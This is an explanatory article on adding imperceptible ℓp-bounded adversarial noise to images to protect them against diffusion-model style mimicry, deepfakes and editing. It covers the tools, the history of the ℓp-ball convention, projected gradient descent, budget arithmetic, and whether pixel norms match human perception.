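# Imperceptible ℓp-bounded perturbations as protection against generative misuse of images

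## Generative misuse of images and the idea of protective noise

Protective noise is a small computed change that the owner of a picture adds before publishing it, to limit what image generators can do with copies that others download. The picture should look the same, or nearly the same, to a person. A generator that trains on it should learn the wrong style or a garbled face, and a generator that edits it should produce an unusable image. The change is called the perturbation, written δ, and consists of one small number for every colour value in the image. If x is the original, the owner publishes x + δ.

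Tools of this kind appeared in early 2023, within months of the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator that anyone can download and retrain at home. Their designers drew on research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network err. Most also followed that field in setting a numerical limit on how much the pixel values may change, and most call the result imperceptible.

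Demand for protection comes from people who cannot simply keep their pictures offline. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 1,100 artists, over 95% of whom posted work online. About half of those who posted online expected to post less or take work down because of AI mimicry, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly hurt their careers.

Asking scrapers to stay away has not worked well. Cara, a portfolio site with 1.5 million registered users, carries "NoAI" tags that tell bots not to collect its images. *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that three people scraped it anyway in August 2026. The first took over 12 million images, then apologised and withdrew the collection. A copycat's collection stayed up on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, despite many takedown requests. Protective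 noise would not have prevented any of this copying, but it is meant to limit what people can do with the copies.

### What misusers do with a published picture

The misuse artists complain about most is style mimicry. To mimic a famous artist, putting their name in a prompt can be enough. The fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski's name appears in as many as 150,000 prompts a month on the image service Midjourney, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*. His name works in prompts because the big training sets already contain many of his paintings labeled with it, and adding noise to his new paintings can't undo that.

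A more targeted method can imitate artists with less work online. A Reddit user trained a copy of a public model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and released the result for anyone to use. Shan and colleagues report that training such a copy takes about 20 pieces and an average of 18 minutes on an old consumer graphics card. They also showed artists the output of models that imitated 23 artists, and 77% of those surveyed judged the imitation successful or very successful.

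The same training works on faces. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. The models had been downloaded just under 15 million times since late 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models the study examined in detail, 96% targeted women, and many appeared to be for making sexual images. Besides celebrities, the targets included Instagram users without a large following, whose posted photos were used for training.

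Editing a published picture doesn't require training a model. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) took a photograph of two men watching tennis, marked everything except their heads as editable, and entered the prompt "A photo of two men in a wedding". Stable Diffusion kept the heads and generated a wedding around them. In 2023, a misuser would typically have run such a model himself. Now GPT-Image, Gemini and Grok Imagine accept an uploaded photograph and a plain-language instruction, and Nasery, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *MIRAGE* that these services produce significantly better results than open-source editors.

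### How a latent diffusion model works, and what personalization changes

Most of the protective tools target latent diffusion models, the design that Stable Diffusion uses. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design. To train a diffusion model, a program mixes varying amounts of random noise into real images, and a neural network has to predict the noise from the mixture. A network that does this well can also make new images by starting from pure noise and removing a bit of predicted noise at a time until an image remains.

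Doing this directly on pixels takes a great deal of computing, much of it spent on fine detail that viewers barely notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore use an encoder E to first compress the picture x into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent z₀ = E(x). With a reduction factor of 8, an image 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. A decoder turns such a grid back into a picture. Developers train the encoder and decoder once and can reuse them for many generators. The denoiser, the network that predicts the noise, works only on latents.

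A separate network turns the text prompt into a list of vectors, c. Cross-attention layers inside the denoiser use c to relate each region of the latent to the words relevant to it.

One step of training then goes as follows. The program picks a picture with its caption, a random step t and some Gaussian noise n, and mixes n into z₀ to get zₜ. The higher t is, the less of the picture survives in the mixture. The denoiser makes its guess, n̂, and training adjusts its weights θ to lower the loss

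L(θ) = 𝔼 ‖n − n̂(zₜ, t, c; θ)‖²

which is the squared distance between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged over pictures, steps and draws of noise. (Papers usually write this noise as ε, a letter that also stands for the size limit on a protective perturbation.)

To generate a picture from a prompt alone, the model starts from a random latent, applies the denoiser repeatedly and decodes the result. To edit a picture, it passes the published file directly to the encoder and starts from a noisy version of the resulting latent. It can also hold some regions fixed, like the two heads in the tennis photograph.

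Personalization means training a model further on a handful of images. In DreamBooth, the most popular method when the protective tools appeared, the misuser pairs each photograph with a caption such as "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is a rare string that comes to stand for the subject, and continues training with the loss above. Training on so few photographs could easily make the model lose its ability to depict other people, so DreamBooth adds a second, weighted copy of the loss, computed on pictures of generic people that the original model generated. Afterwards, the misuser can generate the subject in any setting by including "sks person" in the prompt.

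Two other common methods need less compute. Textual Inversion adjusts only the vectors for a new word and leaves the denoiser unchanged. LoRA freezes the model and trains small extra layers inside it, according to the survey *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Personalization mostly leaves the encoder unchanged, as Liang and Wu (2023) note about DreamBooth in *Mist*. This matters to the owner because a misuser's private model may have a different denoiser from the public one but still compress pictures in exactly the same way.

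### Protection against editing, against fine-tuning, and poisoning

Protecting an image against editing is the simplest technical problem, because the generator's weights stay fixed, the misuser feeds it one picture, and the noise only has to spoil the output. Salman and four colleagues at MIT built PhotoGuard to address this case, and they call adding the noise "immunization".

When someone fine-tunes a model on protected pictures, the noise has to work on a model that changes as it trains on them. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that alters a person's photographs so that a DreamBooth model trained on them produces distorted or unrecognizable people. Glaze, from the SAND Lab at the University of Chicago, alters artists' work so that a model trained on it learns a different style from the one visible in the work. Protection against fine-tuning also depends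 on the share of pictures that carry the noise, since a misuser may find older, unprotected ones. Glaze held up fairly well in its developers' own test of this, in which 87.2% of the artists surveyed still rated it successful when only a quarter of an artist's online work carried the noise.

Noise designed to protect against one of these uses may give no protection against another. Liang and Wu reported that PhotoGuard's perturbations worked against image-to-image generation but failed against Textual Inversion. In response, they designed Mist to protect against DreamBooth, Textual Inversion and image-to-image editing with a single perturbation.

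Nightshade, also from the Chicago lab, tries to corrupt the base model for everybody, whereas Glaze and Mist try to spoil only the copy that one home user fine-tunes on perhaps 10 to 20 images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) based the attack on the observation that a training set of hundreds of millions of images contains few of any particular thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the concepts they checked each appear in less than 0.04% of the captions. Ordinary pictures of a thing also vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas poison images can all shift the model in the same direction. With 50 optimized images, the team had a high probability of making Stable Diffusion XL draw a cow whenever the prompt mentioned a car.

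Poisoning gives the individual owner little protection. A poisoned image does not stop a stranger from copying the artist's style or editing the photograph. Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a deterrent, meant to make training on scraped work expensive for companies that ignore opt-outs. The other tools are meant to protect the person who publishes the image, so it is easier to tell when they have failed.

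The two Chicago tools, Glaze and Nightshade, have been widely downloaded. Ben Zhao, who leads the lab's work on them, told an audience that Glaze had five million downloads in its first 21 months, and University of Chicago Magazine later reported almost seven million. University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reported almost nine million for the two tools together in June 2025. The number of artists using the tools may differ from these counts, because one person may download several versions (the project's home page, Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, now offers 2.2), and users of WebGlaze, a free service that processes pictures on rented servers, need not download anything. PhotoGuard, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are available as research code.

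### The owner moves first

With every tool that protects individual pictures, the owner alters the picture once, publishes x + δ and keeps x private. This is awkward because the misuser controls everything after the download, including which generator and training script to use and whether to crop, compress or clean the file first.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, examined the limits of protective perturbations before image generators were the concern. They studied Fawkes, a program with over 500,000 downloads that altered portraits so that face recognition systems would learn the wrong features, and a similar tool called LowKey. They argue that once someone has scraped a picture, its perturbation has to fool every model later trained on it. A trainer can therefore wait for a newer model. Fawkes came out in July 2020 and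 was ineffective against a recognition model from March 2021. A trainer who does not want to wait can run the public tool on clean photographs, collect before-and-after pairs and teach a model to ignore the difference. The user has no access to the trainer's model and never finds out whether the protection worked. Better noise developed later does not protect pictures that have already been scraped, and because faces change slowly, those pictures are still good enough to train on.

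Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that this carries over to generators, with a forger in place of the face recognition company. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Glaze-protected art using a standard public script instead of the one Glaze's makers had used in their tests, the protection became much weaker, even without any attack on the noise. The two scripts differed mainly in library, model and settings, none of which an artist can control.

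When someone fools a finished model with an altered input, they usually have the advantage because the model's builder has to commit to a defence first. The owner of a published photograph lacks this advantage when trying to prevent editing, because a misuser can keep the file and try it on next year's editor.

The makers of the tools mostly concede the point. Glaze's developers call it "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" on their website and describe it as a way to protect artists while law and regulation catch up. They also keep the source code closed to hinder tailored attacks. Salman and colleagues claim only to make misuse harder, and they want the companies that develop generators, rather than individual users, to implement and support immunization. That would at least give part of the job to companies that also control later models.

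Because the misuser acts after the owner, noise cannot guarantee lasting protection, but it may still make misuse harder. A casual misuser may give up after one bad result. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reply that partial protection can leave people worse off, because some who believe the noise keeps them safe will post photographs they would otherwise never have posted. Whether the deterrent effect outweighs this risk depends on how hard the noise is to defeat and whether the owner can prepare for the model the misuser will use.

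That second condition has become harder to meet. An owner has to compute the perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and it must also work on the misuser's model. In 2023, Van Le and colleagues could treat knowledge of the misuser's generator as a practical assumption, because Stable Diffusion was the only high-quality one open to the public. In 2026, an owner does not know which commercial editor a misuser will pick and cannot inspect the weights of any of them. Nasery and colleagues tested earlier immunization methods, including PhotoGuard, on the current OpenAI, Google and xAI editors and found none effective. Computing a perturbation by querying such a service would take thousands of calls at 15 to 30 seconds each and cost more than 50 dollars per image. Their own method targets the service's content filter instead of the generator, aiming to make the service refuse the edit.

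## The ℓp ball and how it came to define protective noise

Most protective tools limit how much they change an image using a method taken from research on fooling image classifiers. A norm turns the perturbation δ into a single number, which may not exceed a budget ε. The images within the budget form a ball around the original, and the tool searches this ball for the image that most disrupts a generator. Several of the reasons classification researchers adopted the ball do not apply to a picture that its owner is trying to protect.

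### Three ways to measure a perturbation

If δ has n values, its ℓp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Research on images mostly uses the three versions that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares and take the root. It can stay small when a great many values change a little. The ℓ∞ norm is what the formula approaches as p grows, and it equals the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. A limit on it caps each value separately but lets all of them change at once. The ℓ0 norm counts the values that differ at all, however much they differ. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, because doubling δ leaves the count unchanged.)

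The ball of radius ε around an image x contains every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The ball is round under the ℓ2 norm and a cube under the ℓ∞ norm, because ℓ∞ lets each colour value vary independently from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets each stored value rise or fall by at most 8.

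### What a budget of 8/255 allows

A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Suppose a perturbation uses the whole budget and moves every one of them by 8 levels. Its Euclidean length, on the 0-to-1 scale, is

‖δ‖₂ = √786,432 × 8/255 ≈ 886.8 × 0.0314 ≈ 27.8

and no perturbation within the budget can be longer. PSNR, the pixel-difference score in decibels, depends on the mean squared error, which is ‖δ‖₂² divided by n. Here that is (8/255)², so

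PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE) = −20 log₁₀(8/255) ≈ 30.1 dB

The same arithmetic gives the limits for other budgets:

| Budget in ℓ∞ | Greatest ℓ2 length at 512 × 512 | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7.0 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 13.9 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 27.8 | 30.1 dB |
| 12/255 | 41.7 | 26.5 dB |
| 16/255 | 55.6 | 24.0 dB |

Doubling the budget doubles the maximum length and lowers the minimum PSNR by 6 dB. The PSNR figures apply to images of any size, but the lengths depend on resolution, so an ℓ2 budget means little unless the resolution is also given. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, a budget of 8/255 allows a length of 55.6.

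The conversion also works in only one direction. An ℓ2 ball of radius 27.8 contains every image in the 8/255 cube, but it also contains very different images. Turning a 16 × 16 block of black pixels white changes 768 values by 1 each, for an ℓ2 length of 27.7 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. These scores match those of a faint change spread over the whole picture, but nobody would overlook the block. Its ℓ∞ size is 1, the largest possible.

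### Projected gradient descent

With a budget of 8/255, a mid-range colour value can take 17 different levels, and the picture has 786,432 values, so it is impossible to try every image in the ball. Protective tools usually search the ball with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used to attack and train classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For protection, PGD works as follows.

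1. Start with δ = 0, or with a random point in the ball.
2. Feed x + δ to the surrogate model and compute an objective J, a number that rises as the model does worse at its task. Against personalization, J can be the denoiser's own training loss.
3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to the picture. For each colour value, the sign of the gradient tells whether raising or lowering that value would increase J.
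4. Move every value by a small fixed step α in the direction that increases J.
5. Return to the ball. With ℓ∞, this means clipping each δᵢ to the range from −ε to ε, and then clipping x + δ to the range of valid colours.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times, round the result to whole levels and save it.

In symbols, one round is

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇J(x + δ)))

where Π stands for the return to the ball in step 5. With an ℓ2 budget, Π instead shrinks the whole of δ by the factor ε/‖δ‖₂ whenever it has grown too long. Some tools steer the picture's encoding toward that of a chosen target image, in which case J is a distance and the step goes downhill.

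*RotGuard* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a recent tool for protecting portraits, uses ε = 8/255, α = 0.005 and 100 rounds. A step of 0.005 is 1.275 levels. If a colour value starts at 120 and the gradient keeps pointing up, the value reaches 127.65 after six rounds. The seventh step would take it to 128.9, so the clipping puts it back to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the value drops to 126.7, and it may move up and down within its interval for the remaining rounds. A value that starts at 252 can only rise to 255. Only the clipping limits the change, and no step in the loop measures how visible it is.

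An older and quicker method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves to the edge of its interval, so the picture comes out close to the lowest PSNR that the budget allows. Longer searches usually leave many values short of the edge. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, held ten protection methods to a budget of 12/255 and measured average PSNRs between 33.2 and 35.6 dB, well above the 26.5 dB minimum that the budget permits. Those scores correspond to a typical (root-mean-square) change of roughly 4 to 6 levels, where 12 were allowed. The budget therefore limits the change to any one value but is only a rough guide to how much the whole picture changed.

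### How the convention took hold

The first adversarial examples had no budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give a picture x a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every colour value still between 0 and 1

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" made AlexNet, then a leading classifier, label a series of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 256 levels in an 8-bit image. The small size of the changes mattered to the paper's argument because it made the errors startling. Researchers had assumed that a good classifier would give the same answer for images very close to one it had learned, since a change too small to see does not normally turn one kind of object into another. In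 a test on handwritten digits, changes computed to mislead the classifier caused an error every time, while random noise more than ten times as large, enough to make the digits hardly readable, still left it right about half the time.

Szegedy and colleagues gave no reason for choosing the ℓ2 norm and derived no threshold for "small". *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) points out the missing threshold and describes both the ℓ2 norm and the one that followed as proxies for whether people can perceive the change and whether it alters the class.

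Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) next chose ℓ∞ with a fixed budget in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reasoning from the precision of digital images. A file with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond differently to two inputs if every value differs by less than that. An ℓ∞ bound expresses this condition exactly because it limits the largest change to any single value.

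The norm also suited their explanation of why the attacks work. If a model computes a weighted sum w·x, adding δ changes the sum by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the most damaging δ moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the sum by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values, so the effect grows with n even though the budget stays fixed. If all the weights have equal size, noise with random signs typically shifts the sum by only ε·m·√n. For a 512 × 512 colour image, matching the signs of the weights therefore makes the noise almost 900 times as effective at the same budget.

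The argument from precision cannot carry over to protective noise. An owner has to save the protected picture to a file before anyone can download it, and rounding would erase any perturbation finer than the file's precision. Protective noise therefore has to be coarse enough to survive the rounding that was supposed to make small changes irrelevant.

Goodfellow and colleagues did not keep strictly to their own reason either. For their best-known example, a photograph of a panda, they used a budget equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit file. For handwritten digits they allowed changes of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, on the grounds that the digits are essentially black and white and people can still read them without difficulty. Their first reason was that the change is too fine for the file to record, but here they relied on the content staying legible. Developers of a protective tool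 could use legibility to defend a fairly large budget, but they could not then call the result imperceptible.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) observes that how large a change looks to a person depends on the number of pixels changed as well as the largest change to any pixel, whereas ℓ∞ measures only the largest change. It dismisses this as a technical point of little practical importance, which was reasonable for experiments in which only a classifier had to process the result.

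Carlini and Wagner wanted to test defensive distillation, a training method whose developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks under the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms succeeded every time. They chose these norms because most existing work used one of them and because supporters of distillation had claimed security under two. They declined to say which norm was best and wrote that none matches human perception perfectly. Their choice was sound for refuting a claim of security, which has to be tested under the same measure in which it was made, but it gives later researchers no reason to think that these norms match what people see.

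Mądry and colleagues made the ball part of the definition of an attack. They wrote that the set of allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, and they cited Goodfellow's paper for the choice of ℓ∞, calling the ball a natural notion that others had recently studied. They left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Their own contribution was to show that the search inside the ball is manageable. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations but very similar values of the loss, which suggested that a better perturbation would be hard to find with gradients. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs 32 pixels wide, they set ε at 8 levels. RotGuard now uses the same limit when it changes portraits of 1024 × 1024 pixels.

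By the end of the 2010s, papers on attacks used pixel norms largely by convention. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 such papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers did, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, and the rest gave no justification. The convention reached protection partly through Mądry, who worked on attacks and later co-wrote PhotoGuard.

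### What the ball does for classification research

When a classifier changes its answer on an altered image, the new answer counts as an error only if the correct label is still the original one. Classification research therefore needs a set of changes that preserve the true label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explicitly states the field's assumption that small changes under the chosen measure do not change the true class, and so should not change the prediction. With a small enough ball, nobody has to inspect millions of altered images to check their labels.

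Once the set is fixed, training against it becomes a well-defined problem. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as

minimize over θ: 𝔼 [ max over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label, θ the classifier's weights and L its loss. The inner part finds the most harmful allowed perturbation, for which they used PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. If the worst loss in the ball is small, no allowed change can fool the classifier on that picture. The best network they trained on CIFAR-10 was right on 87.3% of unaltered pictures and on 45.8% of pictures after a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, ranks defences by this kind of score, the share of pictures that a model still classifies correctly under every change in an agreed set, and ℓp balls are the sets that researchers have studied most.

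Researchers can use the ℓp ball to evaluate robustness without believing that real attackers stay inside it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too, although robustness inside does not guarantee robustness outside. *RobustBench* likewise treats resistance to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness more broadly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the ball "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

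Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) were more critical in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objecting to the many papers that proposed defences for security reasons but studied an attacker nobody had seen. They argued that anyone who claims a security benefit should name at least one plausible attacker who has to obey the rules of the experiment. They did not object to using small perturbations to study how networks behave. Goodfellow, who had introduced the ℓ∞ limit, was a co-author.

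They then sorted attackers by the inputs each may submit. The most restricted attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways that no human could detect. Others may change it visibly as long as the content survives, submit anything that looks like a genuine input, or submit anything at all. Most real cases involve the less restricted attackers. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognizes the broadcast, but the audience will tolerate odd cropping or a stream filmed off a television screen. Someone who posts intimate images to harass a person needs the victim to be recognizable, but does not need to hide that the image has been altered. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that imperceptibility helps an attacker only if a person checks the inputs, and that no one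 does so in systems built to run automatically at scale.

The owner of a protected picture takes the attacker's place, submitting an altered image in the hope that a model will fail on it. Unlike most attackers, an owner has a real reason to keep the image close to the original. The boxing pirate is still the closer comparison, because in both cases viewers want the content and may tolerate some damage to it.

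### Whether the reasons hold for protected pictures

In classification, the main reason to keep a perturbation within a small ℓp ball is to leave the image's correct label unchanged. Protective noise has no label to preserve, and the image's owner agrees to the change and can inspect it before publishing. Designers of protective tools therefore have to justify the limit in other ways.

The most obvious justification is that the picture has to keep its value. Illustrators find clients through their portfolios, and a photograph covered in coloured grain may not be worth posting. This justifies some limit on the change, but not a requirement that it be undetectable. In most of this literature, "undetectable" means indistinguishable from the original, which people who visit a portfolio never see. Sen and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their experiment, in which participants saw the clean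 picture first. The owner has both versions, and can accept visible texture on a loose sketch but not on a client's portrait. A single limit applied to every colour value in every picture doesn't allow for such choices. It permits the same change in a clear sky as in a patch of gravel, where far fewer people would notice it.

Designers also expect owners to reject tools that leave visible marks. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue for a budget of 4/255 in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* because larger budgets tend to leave noise that people easily see, which makes a tool less suitable for real-world use. This is plausible, but a norm doesn't measure what owners will accept. Millions of downloads of Glaze show that artists want protection, but not how they would have responded to stronger or weaker noise. Protection can also be slow.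 Park and colleagues found that protecting a single 512 × 512 image on a high-end graphics card took about 4 seconds with PhotoGuard and almost 28 minutes with MetaCloak, which optimizes its noise against several surrogate models. An artist with 300 pictures might mind MetaCloak's running time more than a little grain. The adoption argument therefore supports a modest default budget that owners can change, rather than a fixed ceiling.

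Another argument is that a misuser who doesn't notice the noise won't try to remove it. This comes from the assumption in classification, described by Sen and colleagues, that a human inspector screens out suspicious inputs before they reach the model. But a company that scrapes hundreds of millions of pictures doesn't look at them one by one, so visible noise would attract no more attention than invisible noise. A person who fine-tunes a model on twenty pictures probably does look, but if the protection works, they soon find out anyway because the finished model produces garbage. A cautious misuser doesn't need to detect the noise at all, because most of the cleaning methods that Hönig and colleagues tested are simple enough to run on every picture, protected or not.

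Part of the argument still holds. Xu and colleagues warn that tools which push every picture toward one fixed target pattern may leave traces of it, which a skilled person could analyse to recover the original. That is a reason to avoid regular patterns, even faint ones, because software can detect a pattern too faint for the eye by comparing many protected files. Secrecy probably matters more for Nightshade than for the other tools, because a poisoned image has to get past a company's filters to have any effect. Those filters are programs, so a limit based on human eyesight would be the wrong one.

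The last reason is comparability, which may matter most to researchers. Noise that changes a picture more can usually disrupt a generator more, so researchers learn little from comparing tools unless they hold the amount of change constant. Park and colleagues ran eight older tools from the official code and changed only the budget and the surrogate model, but equal budgets did not produce equally visible noise. On face photographs, the LPIPS scores (a learned measure of the difference between two images, where lower means more similar) ranged from 0.174 to 0.244 at the same ℓ∞ budget of 12/255. Because their own method had the highest score, they added a second comparison, using a version with weaker noise that scored within the range of the others.

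The tools compared in *RotGuard* do not all seem to have worked under the same limit. RotGuard's budget is 8/255, and no picture inside that ball can have a PSNR below 30.1 dB. Yet Xiong and colleagues report average PSNRs of 29.3 dB for DeContext and 28.5 dB for IDProtector, two of the tools they compare it with. These two must have exceeded 8/255 on at least some pictures, unless another operation such as resizing lowered their scores. If they did, they had more room to change the picture and still mostly protected it less well, which makes RotGuard's result more impressive, if anything.

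A negative result also means something different for protection than for classification. A classifier that fails against an attack inside the ball also fails against less restricted attackers, because they can use the same attack. Similarly, if noise within 8/255 stops a generator, an owner who tolerates larger changes can do at least as well. But when a bounded tool fails, visible changes or changes of another shape might still have worked, and an experiment confined to the ball cannot rule them out. Hönig and colleagues' argument about the disadvantage of having to act first is broader, because it applies to an owner at any budget.

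### The budgets that protective tools use

Recent papers differ widely in how much change they allow. At the low end, *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026), a study of how the companies that release models could support protection, uses a version of Mist with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and an additional constraint on LPIPS. At the high end, Xu and colleagues report budgets of 32/255 for AdvDM, one of the first tools to raise the denoiser's training loss, and 0.1 for CAAT, which targets the cross-attention layers. They also report that ACE, which pushes all pictures toward a common target, works at 4/255. Glaze limits the LPIPS score instead of a pixel norm.

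| Tool, and the study that reports the setting | Limit | Reason given for it |
|---|---|---|
| Glaze | LPIPS instead of an ℓp norm | Meant to follow the distortion that people perceive |
| Mist variant (Kang and colleagues) | 2/255, plus an LPIPS constraint | None stated with the setting |
| ACE (Xu and colleagues) | 4/255 | Described by Xu and colleagues as a challenging setting |
| HAAD (Xu and colleagues) | 4/255 | Larger budgets leave noise that people easily see |
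| RotGuard (Xiong and colleagues) | 8/255 | Weakens copying of the face while keeping good image quality |
| PDM, PhotoGuard, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth and others (Park and colleagues) | 12/255 | Same budget for every tool in the comparison |
| CAAT (Xu and colleagues) | 0.1, about 25.5/255 | None reported |
| AdvDM (Xu and colleagues) | 32/255 | None reported |

The older tools in the 12/255 row ran at that budget for comparison, and their makers may recommend a different one.

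Raising the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 lowers the minimum possible PSNR from 42 to 18 dB, but papers describe the noise in much the same terms across that range. Kang and colleagues call protective perturbations in general imperceptible and cite AdvDM among their examples, while Xu and colleagues use AdvDM to illustrate budgets large enough for the noise to show. A larger budget also doesn't always mean a larger average change to the picture. RotGuard has a PSNR of 33.3 dB with a budget of 8/255, and the stronger version of Park and colleagues' method has 33.6 dB on faces with 12/255, so the tool with the smaller budget changes the picture slightly more on average.

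The reasons in the table also show what the designers were optimizing. Xiong and colleagues compared several budgets and kept the one that gave a good balance between protection and image-quality scores, so the amount of change they allowed in the image depended partly on its effect on the generator. Xu and colleagues gave priority to making their noise hard to see and ran a user study on how perceptible it is, but they took their budget of 4/255 from ACE.

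## Whether pixel norms measure what people see

Protective noise that stays within 8/255 is not always invisible, even when designers call it imperceptible on that basis. This matters to an owner who wants a published picture to look untouched. Larger changes are not always visible either, though a designer who searches only inside the 8/255 ball may assume they are. A tool confined to the ball never tries the larger changes that people would not notice.

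### Counterexamples in both directions

A word written in grey level 136 on a plain background of grey level 128 changes no colour value by more than 8 levels, so the picture stays inside the 8/255 ball, but most people could read the word on an ordinary screen. If the letters cover 5% of the picture, the PSNR is 43 dB, slightly better than the 42.1 dB minimum under a budget of 2/255. Small changes can also remove something viewers rely on. Borji gives the example of erasing a few important edges, which can greatly alter what people see while the norm stays small.

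Conversely, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but some values along a sharp black-and-white edge jump from 0 to 255, so the ℓ∞ size is at its maximum. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives figures for two photographs, 32 pixels wide, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, and the ℓ2 length was at least 15.83, which means a PSNR below 11 dB. Someone flipping between the two versions would see the picture jump, but a visitor who sees only the shifted one cannot tell that it was changed.

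Both failures occur because the formula uses only the sizes of the changes. Every ℓp norm stays the same if the changes are moved to other pixels or the same δ is added to a different picture. But whether people notice a change depends heavily on where it falls and what surrounds it.

### Why some changes are easier to see

People see contrast, the difference in brightness between a spot and its surroundings, much better than absolute brightness. How much contrast they need to see a pattern depends on how coarse it is. Coarseness is measured as spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. In ordinary indoor light, people are most sensitive to patterns of a few cycles per degree and cannot make out patterns finer than about 50 or 60.

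Whether people see the noise depends on the screen and the viewing distance. At 60 cm, a desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch shows about 40 pixels per degree of visual angle. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next then has 20 cycles per degree, and faint noise that fine is hard to see. Blotches that repeat every ten pixels have 4 cycles per degree, close to where the eye is most sensitive, so they are visible at much lower contrast. Zooming to 200% brings the pixel-level noise down to 10 cycles per degree and makes it easier to see. A sharp phone screen at 30 cm can show more than 90 pixels per degree, which makes the same noise close to the finest detail the eye can see. An owner who checks a protected picture on a phone may approve noise that a client later notices on a monitor.

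Texture hides noise of similar coarseness, an effect called contrast masking. *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* (2024) states that observers are much more sensitive to noise in smooth areas than in highly textured ones. Borji similarly says that noise is easier to notice in sketches because they have no background texture. Comics, logos and flat-colour illustration probably have the same problem.

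How visible a change is also depends on the pixel's brightness, which an ℓ∞ limit ignores. On a typical screen, the light that a pixel emits grows roughly with the stored value to the power 2.2. Raising a value from 128 to 136 adds about 14% more light, while raising it from 240 to 248 adds about 7%. Raising it from 30 to 38 adds 68%, but the eye needs a larger relative change in very dark areas, and reflections on the screen hide much of the difference.

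### What the experiments found

Sen and colleagues measured how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. They recruited 68 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the results of the 42 who passed every attention check. They showed participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels wide. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change until the picture looked just noticeably different. If a norm measured visibility, all changes to one photograph would become just noticeable at about the same value of that norm.

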